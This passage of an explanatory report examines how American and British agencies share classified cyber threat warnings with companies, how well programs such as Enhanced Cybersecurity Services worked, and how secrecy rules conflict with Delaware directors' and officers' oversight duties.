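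In return, members hear from the DoD Cyber Crime Center, a forensics and analysis organization within the Air Force. Terry Kalka, who runs its work with contractors, counted 1,260 threat reports and 131,000 indicators (technical signs of an intrusion that defenders can search for) for fiscal 2025 in a slide presentation, *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*. The center's *DC3 Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 1,296 reports and 170,503 indicators for the calendar year. The center also examines malicious software for members at no charge and analyzes the logs of more than 350 company firewalls, blocking about 46,000 threats a month. When it passes on something a member reported, it leaves out the company's name unless the company agrees otherwise.

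The DoD Cyber Crime Center says it shares downgraded classified information with contractors, meaning that officials have lowered its classification so more people can see it. Kalka said that 95 percent of the center's threat data is not available commercially, but he was recruiting members at the time, and exclusive data is not necessarily useful.

Recipients do not need a clearance to read the unclassified reports, but the reports still come with restrictions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a member company may share them only internally, and only with US citizens who need them. It may use them only on certain networks based in the United States. It may not build them into a product or share them with another company's staff, even staff who hold clearances. The government can make exceptions, for example for a foreign engineer or an outside firm that runs the company's security,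 but the company has to ask.

Members that want classified reports electronically must meet the older and stricter conditions. They need:

- a facility clearance at the Secret level or higher;
- approved storage for Secret material;
- an account for handling government encryption equipment;
- access to the department's secure voice and data systems.

No member has to act on anything it receives, and one that does so acts at its own risk and expense.

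### Why the Pentagon admitted companies without clearances

Until 2024, a contractor needed a facility clearance to join the program. When the department put the program into regulation in 2012, it admitted only cleared contractors that could also store classified material, about 2,650 companies. In 2015 it dropped the storage requirement and opened the program to all cleared contractors, which numbered about 12,000 by 2022.

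As many as 80,000 contractors may have to report intrusions to the Pentagon, but most of them could not join the program that would have sent them warnings. Companies that did not qualify increasingly tried to join. According to the final rule from the Department of Defense (2024), they submitted 10 percent of the program's 80 applications in 2016 and 45 percent of its 266 applications in 2022.

The department stood to benefit from letting them in, because smaller contractors tend to spend less on security, and an intruder who cannot get into Lockheed may find the same drawings at a firm that makes one of its parts. The new rule, which took effect on April 11, 2024, removed the clearance requirement for membership and made an estimated 68,000 more contractors eligible. It kept the requirement for access to classified reports.

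During the public consultation, one commenter asked the department to attach an "impact statement" to warnings for uncleared firms, explaining the context and why it was sending them. For those firms, the statement would have partly substituted for what cleared members learn from the classified reports. The department cited its privacy procedures and classification guide in reply, but did not promise to provide one.

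Companies have been slower to join than the department expected. It forecast 2,580 members in the second year and 8,000 in the ninth. In May 2026, just over two years after the change, Kalka put membership at 1,300 in an interview for *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026). That is less than 2 percent of the companies that may be eligible. The DoD Cyber Crime Center cited "over 1,200" companies in a recruiting notice that spring. The program had briefly stopped admitting new members, which explains part of the shortfall.

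It is unclear how much the program has grown. According to the 2024 rule, it had about 1,000 members at the time. David McKeown, the department's chief information security officer, told reporters that month that there were probably around 1,500, according to the transcript of the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Strategy Off-Camera On-The-Record Media Roundtable*. If he was right, membership has since fallen. But he was answering from memory, and the rule's figure fits better with later counts.

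### The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

The NSA went further and designed a center around people without clearances. It opened the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in December 2020, just as American companies were learning of SolarWinds, a long Russian espionage campaign that had reached many of them through a software supplier. According to SC Media's *NSA’s Cybersecurity Collaboration Center marks a shift in spy agency’s public profile*, General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, reasoned that many of the agency's biggest problems involved private companies, where almost nobody had the clearances to see what the NSA could see. "We normally don't operate off of anything that's less than top secret", he said, but the partners did all their work on unclassified networks.

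Clearing the partners would have been slow and would not have let them put secrets on those networks, so the agency made the information easier to share instead. Morgan Adamski, who ran the center, described the process in SIGNAL Media's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos*. Her staff decided which partners could best use a piece of intelligence. They picked out the parts a company could act on, lowered the classification of those parts as far as possible, and sent them over one of about 350 channels, which included ordinary workplace chat services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams.

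Adamski said this now takes minutes or hours instead of weeks or months. She also called moving information out of a classified environment "a risky decision" but said it had proved worthwhile. If several companies block the same address on the same afternoon, the intruder may notice.

The NSA collects intelligence abroad, and companies give it information it lacks about what is happening on their own networks and their customers'. "We only see part of the picture", Adamski said in a statement that the NSA published. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at SentinelOne, said in CyberScoop's 2022 article *‘No guns, no guards, no gates.’ NSA opens up to outsiders* that either side could send the other some indicators and ask whether it had seen anything similar. In the past, he said, the government had asked for everything and given nothing back. Because the indicators are unclassified,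 the 2025 order suspending clearances at SentinelOne did not in itself rule out such exchanges.

The center is in an ordinary office park in Maryland, outside the NSA's guarded perimeter, and about three quarters of its 36,000 square feet is unclassified space, so visitors from companies can enter fairly easily.

The center has two kinds of partners. The NSA offers free services to any company that has a contract with the Defense Department or access to its non-public information. The services include a filter that stops employees' computers from connecting to malicious sites, a scan of the company's systems for weaknesses visible from the internet, automated tests of its internal network, and threat intelligence. The center also works closely with large internet, cloud and security companies, because a warning to one of them can protect many customers. A partner that receives only unclassified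 information does not have to sign SF 312.

The NSA's legal authority largely confines it to national security systems and the contractors that support them, so a retailer or hospital with no defense work generally cannot enroll. It may still benefit indirectly if its cloud provider or security company is a partner.

The center had about 250 partners in November 2022, about 850 in early 2024 and more than 1,000 that May, according to the NSA (2024). The agency had no such partners in 2020. Most users of the center's services are small and medium-sized firms. Its partners are still few compared with the defense industrial base, which the NSA puts at more than 100,000 companies.

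### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Both of these programs serve mainly defense contractors, but the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 applies to companies of every kind. It required the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security to write procedures for sharing the government's information about cyber threats. The procedures had to cover classified indicators for company representatives with suitable clearances, information that agencies could declassify, and information that was already unclassified. The officials issued them in February 2016.

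The act is not a program that companies join by signing an agreement, and it does not give anyone a clearance or a right to a briefing. Agencies can still keep indicators secret if they prefer. Congress required inspectors general to report every two years on how the sharing was going, including how many clearances the government had authorized for it.

The act matters more to companies for how it treats the information they share themselves. It protects a company from lawsuits over sharing indicators with the government or other companies, provided the company follows the act's rules. It also exempts such sharing from antitrust law and exempts what the government receives from public-records requests. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

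Congress wrote the act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025, as a government shutdown began. The law that ended the shutdown on November 12 revived the act until January 30, 2026, and Congress then extended it through September 30, 2026. Unless Congress renews it again, the act will not protect what companies share after that date, but it will still cover what they shared while it was in force.

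The government can still give classified briefings during a lapse, because they rest on the executive orders described earlier, and the Defense Department's program has its own legal basis. A lapse is more likely to make companies share less in return, because their lawyers will want to review each disclosure. Over time, this could hurt the briefings, since the agencies rely on companies to tell them what the hackers are doing inside American networks.

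### Britain's Industry 100

The American programs send information to companies. Britain does this too, but it also brings company employees into the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, through a scheme called Industry 100. Companies lend employees to the centre part-time, often for a day a week or less, and continue to pay them. The name comes from the government's original plan, announced when the centre's headquarters opened in February 2017, to invite up to 100 people.

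These secondees need security clearances. They work alongside government analysts long enough to ask questions and correct mistakes about how companies operate, which an executive can hardly do at a one-day briefing. But their job is to help the centre, not to collect warnings for their employers. A secondee who learns of a threat to her own company is in the same position as a cleared American employee, and the Official Secrets Act applies to what she has heard.

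### The Supermicro dispute

Outsiders usually cannot find out what officials told a company in a classified briefing. The longest public argument over the contents of such a briefing concerns Supermicro, a Californian maker of computer servers. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *The Big Hack* that Chinese agents had arranged for factories to add tiny spy chips to Supermicro's circuit boards. The magazine said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that the FBI was investigating. It cited 17 people, nearly all anonymous, and explained that some of the information was classified.

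The companies denied the account in unusually specific terms. Apple said that it had never found malicious chips in its servers and had never been in contact with the FBI or any other agency about such an incident. It added that it was under no gag order or other confidentiality obligation, in an attempt to rule out the possibility that one had forced it to issue a false denial. Amazon also rejected the account, and Supermicro said that no government agency had ever contacted it about the matter. Supermicro hired an investigations firm, which tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware.

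Officials mostly sided with the companies. The Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, said he had seen no evidence of such tampering. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told senators to be careful what they read, but said the bureau's policy was to neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

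Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*, for which it said it had interviewed more than 50 people. The article described several episodes, some involving altered software instead of added chips. Mike Janke, an investor who let Bloomberg use his name, said that two companies he advised had received FBI briefings about malicious chips on Supermicro boards. Supermicro called the article a mishmash of inaccurate allegations and said again that neither the government nor any customer had told it about the supposed investigations.

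Outsiders can check Bloomberg's most striking claim, that Supermicro boards carried spy chips, despite the secrecy. Supermicro sold its boards all over the world, and any owner could take one apart. Nobody has publicly produced a board with a spy chip on it, which counts against the claim whatever the FBI's files contain.

The other dispute is over what officials told companies, and the public has very little evidence about it. If a briefing was classified, those who attended could not confirm it even to their own press office, so a company could deny in good faith something that one of its cleared employees knew to be true. But it would be unfair to dismiss the denials for that reason, because a company that never had a briefing would say exactly what Apple and Supermicro said and would have no way to prove it was true.

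Bloomberg's sources could also have misled its readers without lying. An official might have described a suspicion that later came to nothing, or a method of attack that the government thought possible. Someone who heard this once, without being able to keep notes, might well remember it as something that had happened. They could not check their memory with a colleague who had not been there, and a reporter could not ask to see the slides.

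## Acting on a warning that cannot be repeated

Suppose an agency tells a company's security analyst, in a secure room, that a foreign group is controlling machines on the company's network, and gives her the internet address the group is using. Back at her desk, she could probably find the affected machines in minutes by searching the company's traffic records for that address. But the address is classified, and typing it into the search box would copy it onto a computer that isn't authorized to hold it.

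The copy would also spread. Search tools usually record what people search for, and uncleared administrators can read those records. If she blocked the address at the firewall, it would appear in a rule list the whole network team can see. A serious investigation also needs people to examine disks, reset passwords and rebuild servers. Many of these people may come from an outside firm, and she could not tell most of them what they were looking for.

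Government agencies have the same trouble on their own networks. The Commerce and Justice departments reported that they could not use indicators from classified sources to protect unclassified systems because they had no way to transfer them, according to the inspectors general's latest joint review of information sharing, the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). These departments have plenty of cleared employees, so clearances alone do not solve the problem.

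### Declassifying the indicator

The simplest solution is for the agency that classified the address to declassify it. An official there weighs the risk to the source against the benefit to the company. If the official agrees to release the address, anyone at the company can use it.

Someone must then move the address from a classified computer to an ordinary one, which takes longer than one might expect. The intelligence agencies exchange indicators through a tool that has a Top Secret version and an unclassified one. Indicators pass automatically from the unclassified version to the Top Secret one, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023). A person must review and transfer each item going the other way, even if it was never classified. The Government Accountability Office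 (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that CISA and others planned to make such releases easier, and it noted those plans again in a 2025 review. The inspectors general still listed the transfer problem as a barrier for 2023 and 2024.

Delay matters because intruders change their addresses. Treasury officials told the inspectors general in 2023 that overclassification could significantly delay or prevent the analysis of an indicator. In the 2025 review, the department's security operations center reported receiving information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. In GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), representatives of a nonfederal organization said the FBI had briefed them on a threat about five months after it was identified. Classification may not have caused either delay. Staff at the NSA's collaboration center now release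 some information within hours, so an agency can do this quickly if it assigns people to the work.

GAO (2023) found that 13 federal and nonfederal organizations named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a challenge. The same number named a shortage of money and resources, and 10 named a lack of timely sharing.

### Tear lines

An agency that cannot release a whole report may release part of it as a tear line. The name comes from paper reports, on which the releasable text sat below a line where the reader could tear the page. An analyst rewrites the warning without anything that would reveal its source. The agency that collected the information then approves the wording and marks it with a lower classification or none. Recipients may pass on the approved text but nothing from the report above it.

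For example, the full report might describe an intercepted conversation in which a hacker mentions a server he has rented. The tear line might contain only the server's address and advice to block it.

The Treasury Department does something similar for banks. Its cybersecurity office takes intelligence, mostly from the department's own intelligence office, and writes unclassified versions of the useful parts. The intelligence office checks these before they go to financial companies. The cybersecurity office produced 11 of these circulars across 2021 and 2022.

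A tear line omits much of the explanation. Treasury officials said that indicators from other agencies were typically classified, and that declassified ones often arrived without any context. A defender who receives only an IP address does not know when the intruder used it, what for, or how sure the agency is. Hosting companies rent the same address to one customer after another, so an address a hacker used in March may belong to an unrelated business by June. The defender can block the address with little trouble, but if she finds it in an old log, she may not know whether to worry.

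Companies also already receive many bare indicators. Homeland Security's free, automated and unclassified exchange received about 1 million indicators and defensive measures in 2023 and more than 10 million in 2024. Commerce officials complained that many lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant, and Energy officials reported "information-sharing fatigue" among companies. CISA now scores each item so that recipients can filter them. Companies could easily overlook a tear line that contains only an address among so many other indicators.

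### Asking an unclassified question

The agency can keep the address classified and approve an unclassified question that leads the company's staff to the intrusion in their own logs. The question might be what overnight connections the engineering servers have made since March. The logs are unclassified, so staff can show what they find to anyone, including an outside firm.

Since even a hint may need the agency's permission, the cleared analyst should ask the briefer to approve exact words she can repeat to her colleagues. They then run the search without knowing what prompted it. If they find the wrong thing and stop, she may need to ask the agency again before telling them to keep looking, since that would also be a hint.

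It is hard to decide how broad the question should be. A question about one server on one night might turn up 50 connections and practically identify the address. A question about the whole network over a year might turn up millions, and the staff would need some other reason to pick out the right one. The method also fails if the company has already deleted the records. If the search finds nothing, the briefed employee's colleagues may reasonably decide the concern was unfounded, and she cannot explain why she still thinks otherwise.

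Despite these problems, a question takes little effort to ask and can reach a company quickly. It is probably most useful when the company keeps good records and the intruder's behavior is unusual enough for staff to recognize without being told the secret.

### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

The government can also give the indicator to a cleared service provider, such as an internet company that carries the target's traffic. The provider applies it on equipment approved for classified information, so the target needs no clearance and never sees the indicator.

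In 2011 the Pentagon began a pilot program with some of the largest American weapons makers, including Lockheed Martin. The government gave internet providers signatures, which are patterns that identify malicious traffic, and the providers used them to scan the traffic of contractors that paid for the service. The pilot was planned for 90 days but ran for nearly two years, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012). Homeland Security took over relations with the internet providers in January 2012. In February 2013 President Obama ordered the department to extend the program to all 16 sectors that the government designates as critical infrastructure. The program became known as Enhanced Cybersecurity Services.

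The Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's audit *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) reports that other agencies supplied the program with indicators, some classified as high as Top Secret with SCI restrictions. Homeland Security's analysts reviewed each one for relevance and personal information, then sent the approved ones to accredited providers over a classified link. A company that operated critical infrastructure could also receive the indicators directly, to protect only its own network, if it met the same security requirements as a provider.

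By 2021 any organization based in the United States could enroll, and AT&T, Lumen and Viasat were selling the service, according to CISA (2021). Customers could choose among three kinds of protection:

- a block on connections to malicious domain names;
- a filter for malicious emails;
- analysis of traffic records, with an alert to the customer if something malicious appeared.

CISA's *Detection and Prevention* described the program as "not a threat feed". Customers received protection but not the indicators, so they could not search employees' laptops or old logs for them. A provider could act only on traffic it handled, so it would probably not see an intruder moving between a customer's internal servers.

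Few companies joined at first. In May 2014 the program had 40 participating companies and other bodies. Two months earlier, the service had reached only three of the 16 sectors (defense, energy and communications). Only two providers were operating. Another 22 companies had signed agreements to become providers or protect themselves, but most lacked the necessary security, and vetting could take eight months. The inspector general also blamed poor outreach, because Homeland Security had left most of the selling to the providers.

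The audit also raised doubts about the indicators. Homeland Security sent 50 to 60 of them three times a week. One of the two providers said some were redundant and most were unclassified and available elsewhere. The department's analysts could not check whether the indicators were accurate or unique to the program. By the time the audit came out, the department had installed a Top Secret system to help manage the indicators and had agreed to improve outreach and speed up vetting.

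CISA shut the program down in December 2023. It had found that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff "than any assumed successes warranted", the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General reported in 2025. The word "assumed" suggests that CISA may never have measured the successes. When it ended the program, CISA also retired EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, which had used classified indicators to protect civilian federal agencies, and replaced it with a service that filters domain names. CISA switched to sharing unclassified indicators and shared no classified ones in 2024.

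### Clearing more responders

If more of a company's staff had clearances, the analyst could discuss the warning with a colleague. They could judge its urgency together, agree on a question for the agency to approve, and persuade a manager to pay for the search. But none of them could put the address into an ordinary company system.

In October 2018 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Chertoff Group ran an exercise in which former officials and executives responded to a simulated cyberattack on the United States. The participants discussed vetting a broad set of company employees in advance, so that the government could activate their clearances in an emergency. According to the foundation's *U.S. Government and Private Industry Must Prepare for Cyber-Enabled Economic Warfare Escalations* (2019), participants thought the government was granting clearances unevenly, both between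 and within industries. A former Pentagon official said that officials too often refused to talk because something was classified, when they could "clear anybody in".

The government does clear some people for this purpose, but not many. The joint reviews give these numbers of clearances authorized for sharing cyber threat information with companies:

| Year | Homeland Security | FBI |
|---|---|---|
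| 2021 | 236 | 39 |
| 2022 | 506 | 31 |
| 2023 | 256 | 12 |
| 2024 | 396 | 19 |

The FBI's 2024 figure of 19 people includes seven whose background investigations were unfinished when the inspectors general reported. The FBI can also grant short-term access after a shorter background check. The Defense Department authorizes no clearances specifically for this purpose, though many contractors' employees hold them for other work.

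The inspectors general counted the clearances agencies authorized, but not how many people used them. Some seem to have gone largely unused in 2024, when Homeland Security authorized 396 clearances but shared no classified indicators. The people it cleared may still have learned something from other agencies. Some parts of the Justice Department gave classified briefings to cleared company staff in 2023 and 2024, and Treasury officials had earlier attended classified meetings with bank officials whom Homeland Security had cleared.

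The Pentagon also came to share less classified information. The DoD Cyber Crime Center gave its contractor program five classified products in 2021 and 2022, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General. In the following two years, the department shared no classified indicators or defensive measures with companies.

### Evidence from the 2011 pilot

The pilot that became Enhanced Cybersecurity Services was a good chance to test whether secret indicators catch attacks that companies would otherwise miss. Carnegie Mellon University evaluated it for the Pentagon and had finished by January 2012. According to Reuters' *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012), Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's chief cyber official, said the study had revealed some challenges, but he thought the pilot had shown it could provide "some additional measure of protection".

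A blog post from the University of Maryland (2012) gave a less favorable account the same month. It said the study was unreleased, and that people described it as showing that industry already had substantial defenses and gained very little from the sharing. This is secondhand and deserves limited weight. Outsiders cannot tell from such accounts how the evaluators counted detections or whether the companies' own tools would have caught the same attacks a week later.

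The pilot's 17 contractors were also an unusual group. They included the country's biggest weapons makers, which could afford strong security of their own. A small manufacturer might have gained more from the same signatures. But foreign intelligence services have more reason to attack Lockheed Martin than most companies, so secret information about them should have been especially relevant to the participants.

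Officials were more enthusiastic in public. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, said in August 2011 that the government had what some called a "special sauce" of malicious code signatures, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. About halfway through the planned 90-day pilot, he said it had already "shown us hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen", according to DVIDS (2011), a military news service. It isn't clear whether "us" meant the contractors or the government. Either way, a count of signatures does not show how many attacks would otherwise have succeeded. The head of U.S. Cyber Command later conceded the pilot had some early shortcomings but said industry doesn't always see attempted attacks, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD How To Better*.

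Five of the 17 contractors withdrew during the test, while the other 12 stayed. One of the internet providers left at the end. The contractors had been paying for the scanning, so the withdrawals suggest that those five saw better uses for the money.

### How much secret indicators add

The evidence suggests that a regular supply of secret indicators adds little to what companies can buy or get free. A provider that received the indicators said most were available elsewhere. CISA ran the program for years and judged that it was not worth the cost, even though closing it meant admitting this about a presidential initiative. Security companies protect customers around the world and see many of the same intruders that intelligence agencies do, and they can send out new indicators without having them declassified.

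The most secret part of a warning is often who is behind the attack, and companies disagree about whether they need to know. At the 2018 exercise, the chief security officer of a large telecommunications company said it "really couldn't care less" whether an attacker was a state, a criminal gang or a lone hacker. He wanted to know what the malware was and how to stop it. A senior vice president at a bank disagreed, because the bank had prepared defenses against particular groups and could use them if it knew which group was attacking.

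The case for secret indicators is that they may matter most in a few attacks that nobody else can see. A careful intruder might use a server against only one company, so no security firm would encounter it, but an agency reading the intruder's messages could still know about it. A program's average results would not reveal the value of such a case, because the program could send out thousands of redundant indicators and still justify its cost by preventing the theft of one fighter design or one AI model's weights.

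Counting new indicators can also leave out the value of an explanation. Morgan Adamski of the NSA told Federal News Network that companies see a lot of malicious activity but may not understand it or know who is responsible. An agency might therefore help a company by telling it which of its many familiar alerts to take seriously. That would not count as a new detection, because the company's tools had already raised the alert.

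The failure of Enhanced Cybersecurity Services is good evidence against distributing secret indicators in bulk through a few accredited providers, but weaker evidence against warning one company about one intruder, which the program was not built to do. Some indicators may also have lost their value before they reached a network. For example, if no commercial firm knew about an address on Monday but all of them knew about it by the time a provider received it on Friday, the intelligence was useful but delivered too slowly.

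### Data that would settle the question

Much of the public data measures activity. The joint reviews count clearances and indicators, and in both 2023 and 2025 the inspectors general, who were checking whether agencies had carried out the law, judged that sharing had improved. These counts provide little evidence of whether companies became safer. The number of indicators that Homeland Security received through its automated exchange fell from 9.9 million in 2021 to 0.8 million in 2022, then rose to 10.3 million in 2024, but there is no reason to think that the security of American networks changed in proportion.

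A better test would follow individual secret indicators from collection to use. For each one, agencies would need to record:

- when they learned of it, when it reached a defender, and when it first appeared in commercial or public sources;
- whether it matched activity on a company's network, and whether that activity was a real intrusion;
- whether the company's existing tools had already caught the intrusion or would probably have caught it soon afterward;
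- what the intruder took or could have taken, and what it cost to deliver the indicator, including any loss of the intelligence source.

The timing would distinguish useless intelligence from useful intelligence that arrived late. Suppose 40 of 1,000 secret indicators had never appeared in any commercial source, and three of those 40 exposed real intrusions. Whether this justified the program would depend on what the three intruders were after. If another 200 were exclusive to the agency when it collected them but public by the time they reached a company, the agency should try releasing such indicators faster before giving up on sharing them.

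Agencies could run part of this test on old cases. They could take indicators they have since declassified, ask companies to search stored logs for them, and compare the dates with those in commercial databases. The sample would include only indicators that officials were willing to release, which may be less sensitive and less valuable than the rest. Cleared evaluators could make the same comparison for indicators that remain secret and publish only the totals.

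## What a cleared employee may tell the board

Sitting on the board does not give a director the right to hear classified information. Directors must meet the same three conditions as anyone else, including a need-to-know. A security chief who has attended a Secret briefing may therefore be able to discuss it with a cleared engineer two levels below her but not with the chair of the board.

These secrecy rules are in tension with corporate law. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors have a duty to oversee the company, and officers have a duty to report bad news to them.

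### Which officials must be cleared

The three officials who must hold clearances at a cleared company need not be directors, although the senior management official is usually the chief executive and so usually sits on the board. Under the eCFR text of the NISPOM rule, anyone else with a majority stake in the company, or with authority to influence its management or its classified work, must be either cleared or excluded. This includes the rest of the board. The agency that oversees the company makes the final decision on each person.

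The chairman of the board once had to be cleared too, according to an older model resolution from the Defense Security Service, now the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The current rule does not name the chairman. The agency can still require the chairman to be cleared, but if it doesn't, a cleared company may have no cleared director apart from its chief executive.

A new chief executive may also have to wait for the government to process a clearance, and until then cannot hear a classified warning about the company. During the wait, the board may exclude the new executive from classified information, provided that another employee with a clearance at the company's level can take over the post's security duties.

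### What an exclusion resolution commits directors to

To exclude a director from classified information, the board passes a resolution using the wording in the NISPOM rule and sends a copy to the agency. The resolution affirms that the director will not need or have any of the classified information the company receives, and can be "effectively and formally excluded from" all of it. It also affirms that the director's position would not enable them to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A second version excludes a director only from the higher levels of classified information, for example when the director has a Secret clearance and the company has a Top Secret one.

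The board uses the words "will not require" to record that the director can do the job without the company's classified information. The exclusion isn't limited to contract work, so it covers a warning about the company's own network as well as radar plans. If an agency later wanted to brief an excluded director, the board would presumably have to amend the resolution first, unless the agency used its separate power to grant access outside the industrial program.

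The statement about the director's position makes more sense as an assurance that excluded directors will not interfere in classified work than as a literal claim. Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, and a board that can dismiss the chief executive can surely affect how the company performs its contracts. Excluded directors keep their authority over the cybersecurity budget, executive pay and the sale of a division. The temporary version leaves the statement out, perhaps because a chief executive can so obviously affect how the company performs its contracts.

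Companies under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission follow its *Key personnel* (1997), a similar rule with stricter wording. Excluded directors "may not occupy" a position from which they could adversely affect classified activities, and the board must name each of them in its records.

Neither rule releases an excluded director from duties under state law.

### What Delaware expects of directors and officers

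Vice Chancellor Travis Laster traced the history of the oversight duty in a 2023 Delaware opinion. In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up reporting systems that bring "timely, accurate information" to senior managers and the board. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they set up no system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, "thus disabling themselves from being informed" of problems. Plaintiffs must show bad faith, which is difficult.

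In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder suit proceed past the first stage against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker linked to a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had seen positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court reasoned that directors must at least try to monitor a risk so central to the business.

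Shareholders have had less success in suits over hacking. After intruders stole guest records from Marriott, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, dismissed a suit against the directors in 2021. Marriott's charter protected them from liability for carelessness, so the plaintiffs had to show disloyalty. The board had received regular reports on cybersecurity. In 2022 the court dismissed a similar suit over the Russian intrusion at SolarWinds, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. The SolarWinds committees in charge of cybersecurity had not reported to the full board about it for about two years. The court criticized this but did not consider it bad faith. It left open how far the oversight duty covers a business risk such as hacking, as opposed to lawbreaking by the company itself.

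Directors can also ask for information themselves. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a director inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the position, and the courts have read this right very broadly. But the right is against the company, so it covers the server logs and the security department's accounts but not a classified warning, which stays under the government's control even when an employee has heard it.

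Laster's 2023 opinion extended the oversight duty to officers. Shareholders of McDonald's accused David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. Fairhurst replied that only directors had a duty of oversight. Laster disagreed because officers run a company every day, while a board may meet six to ten times a year. Directors therefore depend on officers to notice red flags and either deal with them or report them upward. Officers generally answer only for their own areas, but any of them might have to speak up about a sufficiently prominent red flag.

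The court dismissed the shareholders' suit on March 1, 2023, and held that they had not stated a claim against the directors, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The dismissal did not undo the ruling on officers.

### When the security chief learns a serious fact

Suppose the security chief of a Delaware company learns in a Secret briefing that a foreign state has been copying the designs of its main product since the spring. None of the directors has a clearance. Her problem can be set out in five steps:

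1. She is an officer, and network security is her area.
2. Officers must deal with red flags in their areas or report them upward.
3. The theft is a red flag, and she can't deal with it alone, because the response needs money that only the board can approve.
4. The directors are not authorized to hear about the theft, so if she tells them she breaks her agreement with the government and perhaps the criminal law.
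5. Whatever she does, she fails in a duty to the company or to the government.

The first step may not hold, because many security chiefs rank below the senior officers Laster was discussing. The third is also uncertain, because "red flags" in the oversight cases have usually meant wrongdoing by the company's own people. Neither point helps her much, because employees are also agents of the company, and agents have a broader duty to pass on facts they know the company would want.

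The second step fails. Laster based the officers' duty partly on agency law, quoting a passage from the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of that law. That passage requires agents to pass on facts only if they can do so without violating "a superior duty owed by the agent to another person". A nondisclosure agreement with the United States, backed by criminal statutes, looks very much like a superior duty. Moreover, officers are liable for oversight failures only if they act in bad faith, and it is hard to see bad faith in obeying federal law. If the two duties conflicted, federal law would prevail over Delaware's.

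This is a prediction about what a court would do. Laster had no reason to apply the exception, since the case did not involve government secrets, and the other Delaware decisions described here did not test it either. A suit that raised the question directly might never reach a ruling, because the shareholders would have to prove what the briefer said, and the government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the US Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit because the courts could not decide a key defense without exposing secrets.

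The exception would excuse the security chief only for withholding the secret itself. She must still report what she knows from unclassified sources, including anything her staff find in the company's logs. If she already suspected a theft before the briefing, she can't use the briefing as a reason to stay silent about that suspicion. She should also ask the agency for something she can tell the board, and keep a record of the request.

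She must not mislead the directors either. If one asks whether the company knows of any current intrusion, "no" would be false, and pointedly refusing to answer might reveal the secret. So she needs to agree on a reply with the agency before the meeting.

Her position is easier if the company has a facility clearance, because the senior management official is then cleared too. The duty in the McDonald's case allows an officer to report to a more senior officer, so she can tell him if he has a need to know, but he then has the same difficulty with the board.

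The directors run little legal risk by passing exclusion resolutions, because they are following a federal procedure and Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on what officers report. A shareholder might still argue that the directors had prevented themselves from learning about problems, which *Stone* warns against. Their defense would be weaker if they had made no other arrangement for hearing about security.

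### A committee of cleared directors

Some defense contractors send classified business to a committee whose members all have clearances. Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026) requires at least three directors, all independent of management. At least one must also sit on the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts, so that someone who knows about a classified problem is present when directors discuss its possible cost.

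Cubic, which makes military training systems and transit fare equipment, has a committee whose charter covers classified programs with special operational or reputational risks and projects with significant financial risks. The board, management or another committee can refer other classified issues to it. A warning about the company's own network would seem to qualify.

The other directors can find out who sits on such a committee, whether they have clearances and how often they meet, but not whether the facts the committee heard were right or whether it asked sensible questions. Cubic's committee evaluates its own performance every year and reports the results to the board, but the evaluation is of limited use when the board can't see the work. After the SolarWinds ruling, directors who hear little from a committee will seldom be liable for that alone, though this doesn't mean the company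 is any safer.

A board can depend less on reports by letting the committee decide. Delaware allows committees to exercise most of a board's powers, so the cleared directors could approve an emergency budget themselves, and the full board would see the amount but not the reason for it.

A cleared employee can share a classified warning only with directors who also hold clearances. Lockheed has many classified contracts to justify clearing its directors, but a retailer has none. Even a cleared director may lack a need to know about a particular warning, or access to the compartment that contains it.

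### Leaving the decision to cleared officers

A board without cleared outside directors can authorize officers to act on its behalf. It might let the chief executive and the security chief spend up to $10 million a year on urgent security work without explaining each item. This fits the NISPOM rule that the senior management official must stay fully informed about the facility's classified operations and cannot delegate accountability for the facility to a subordinate.

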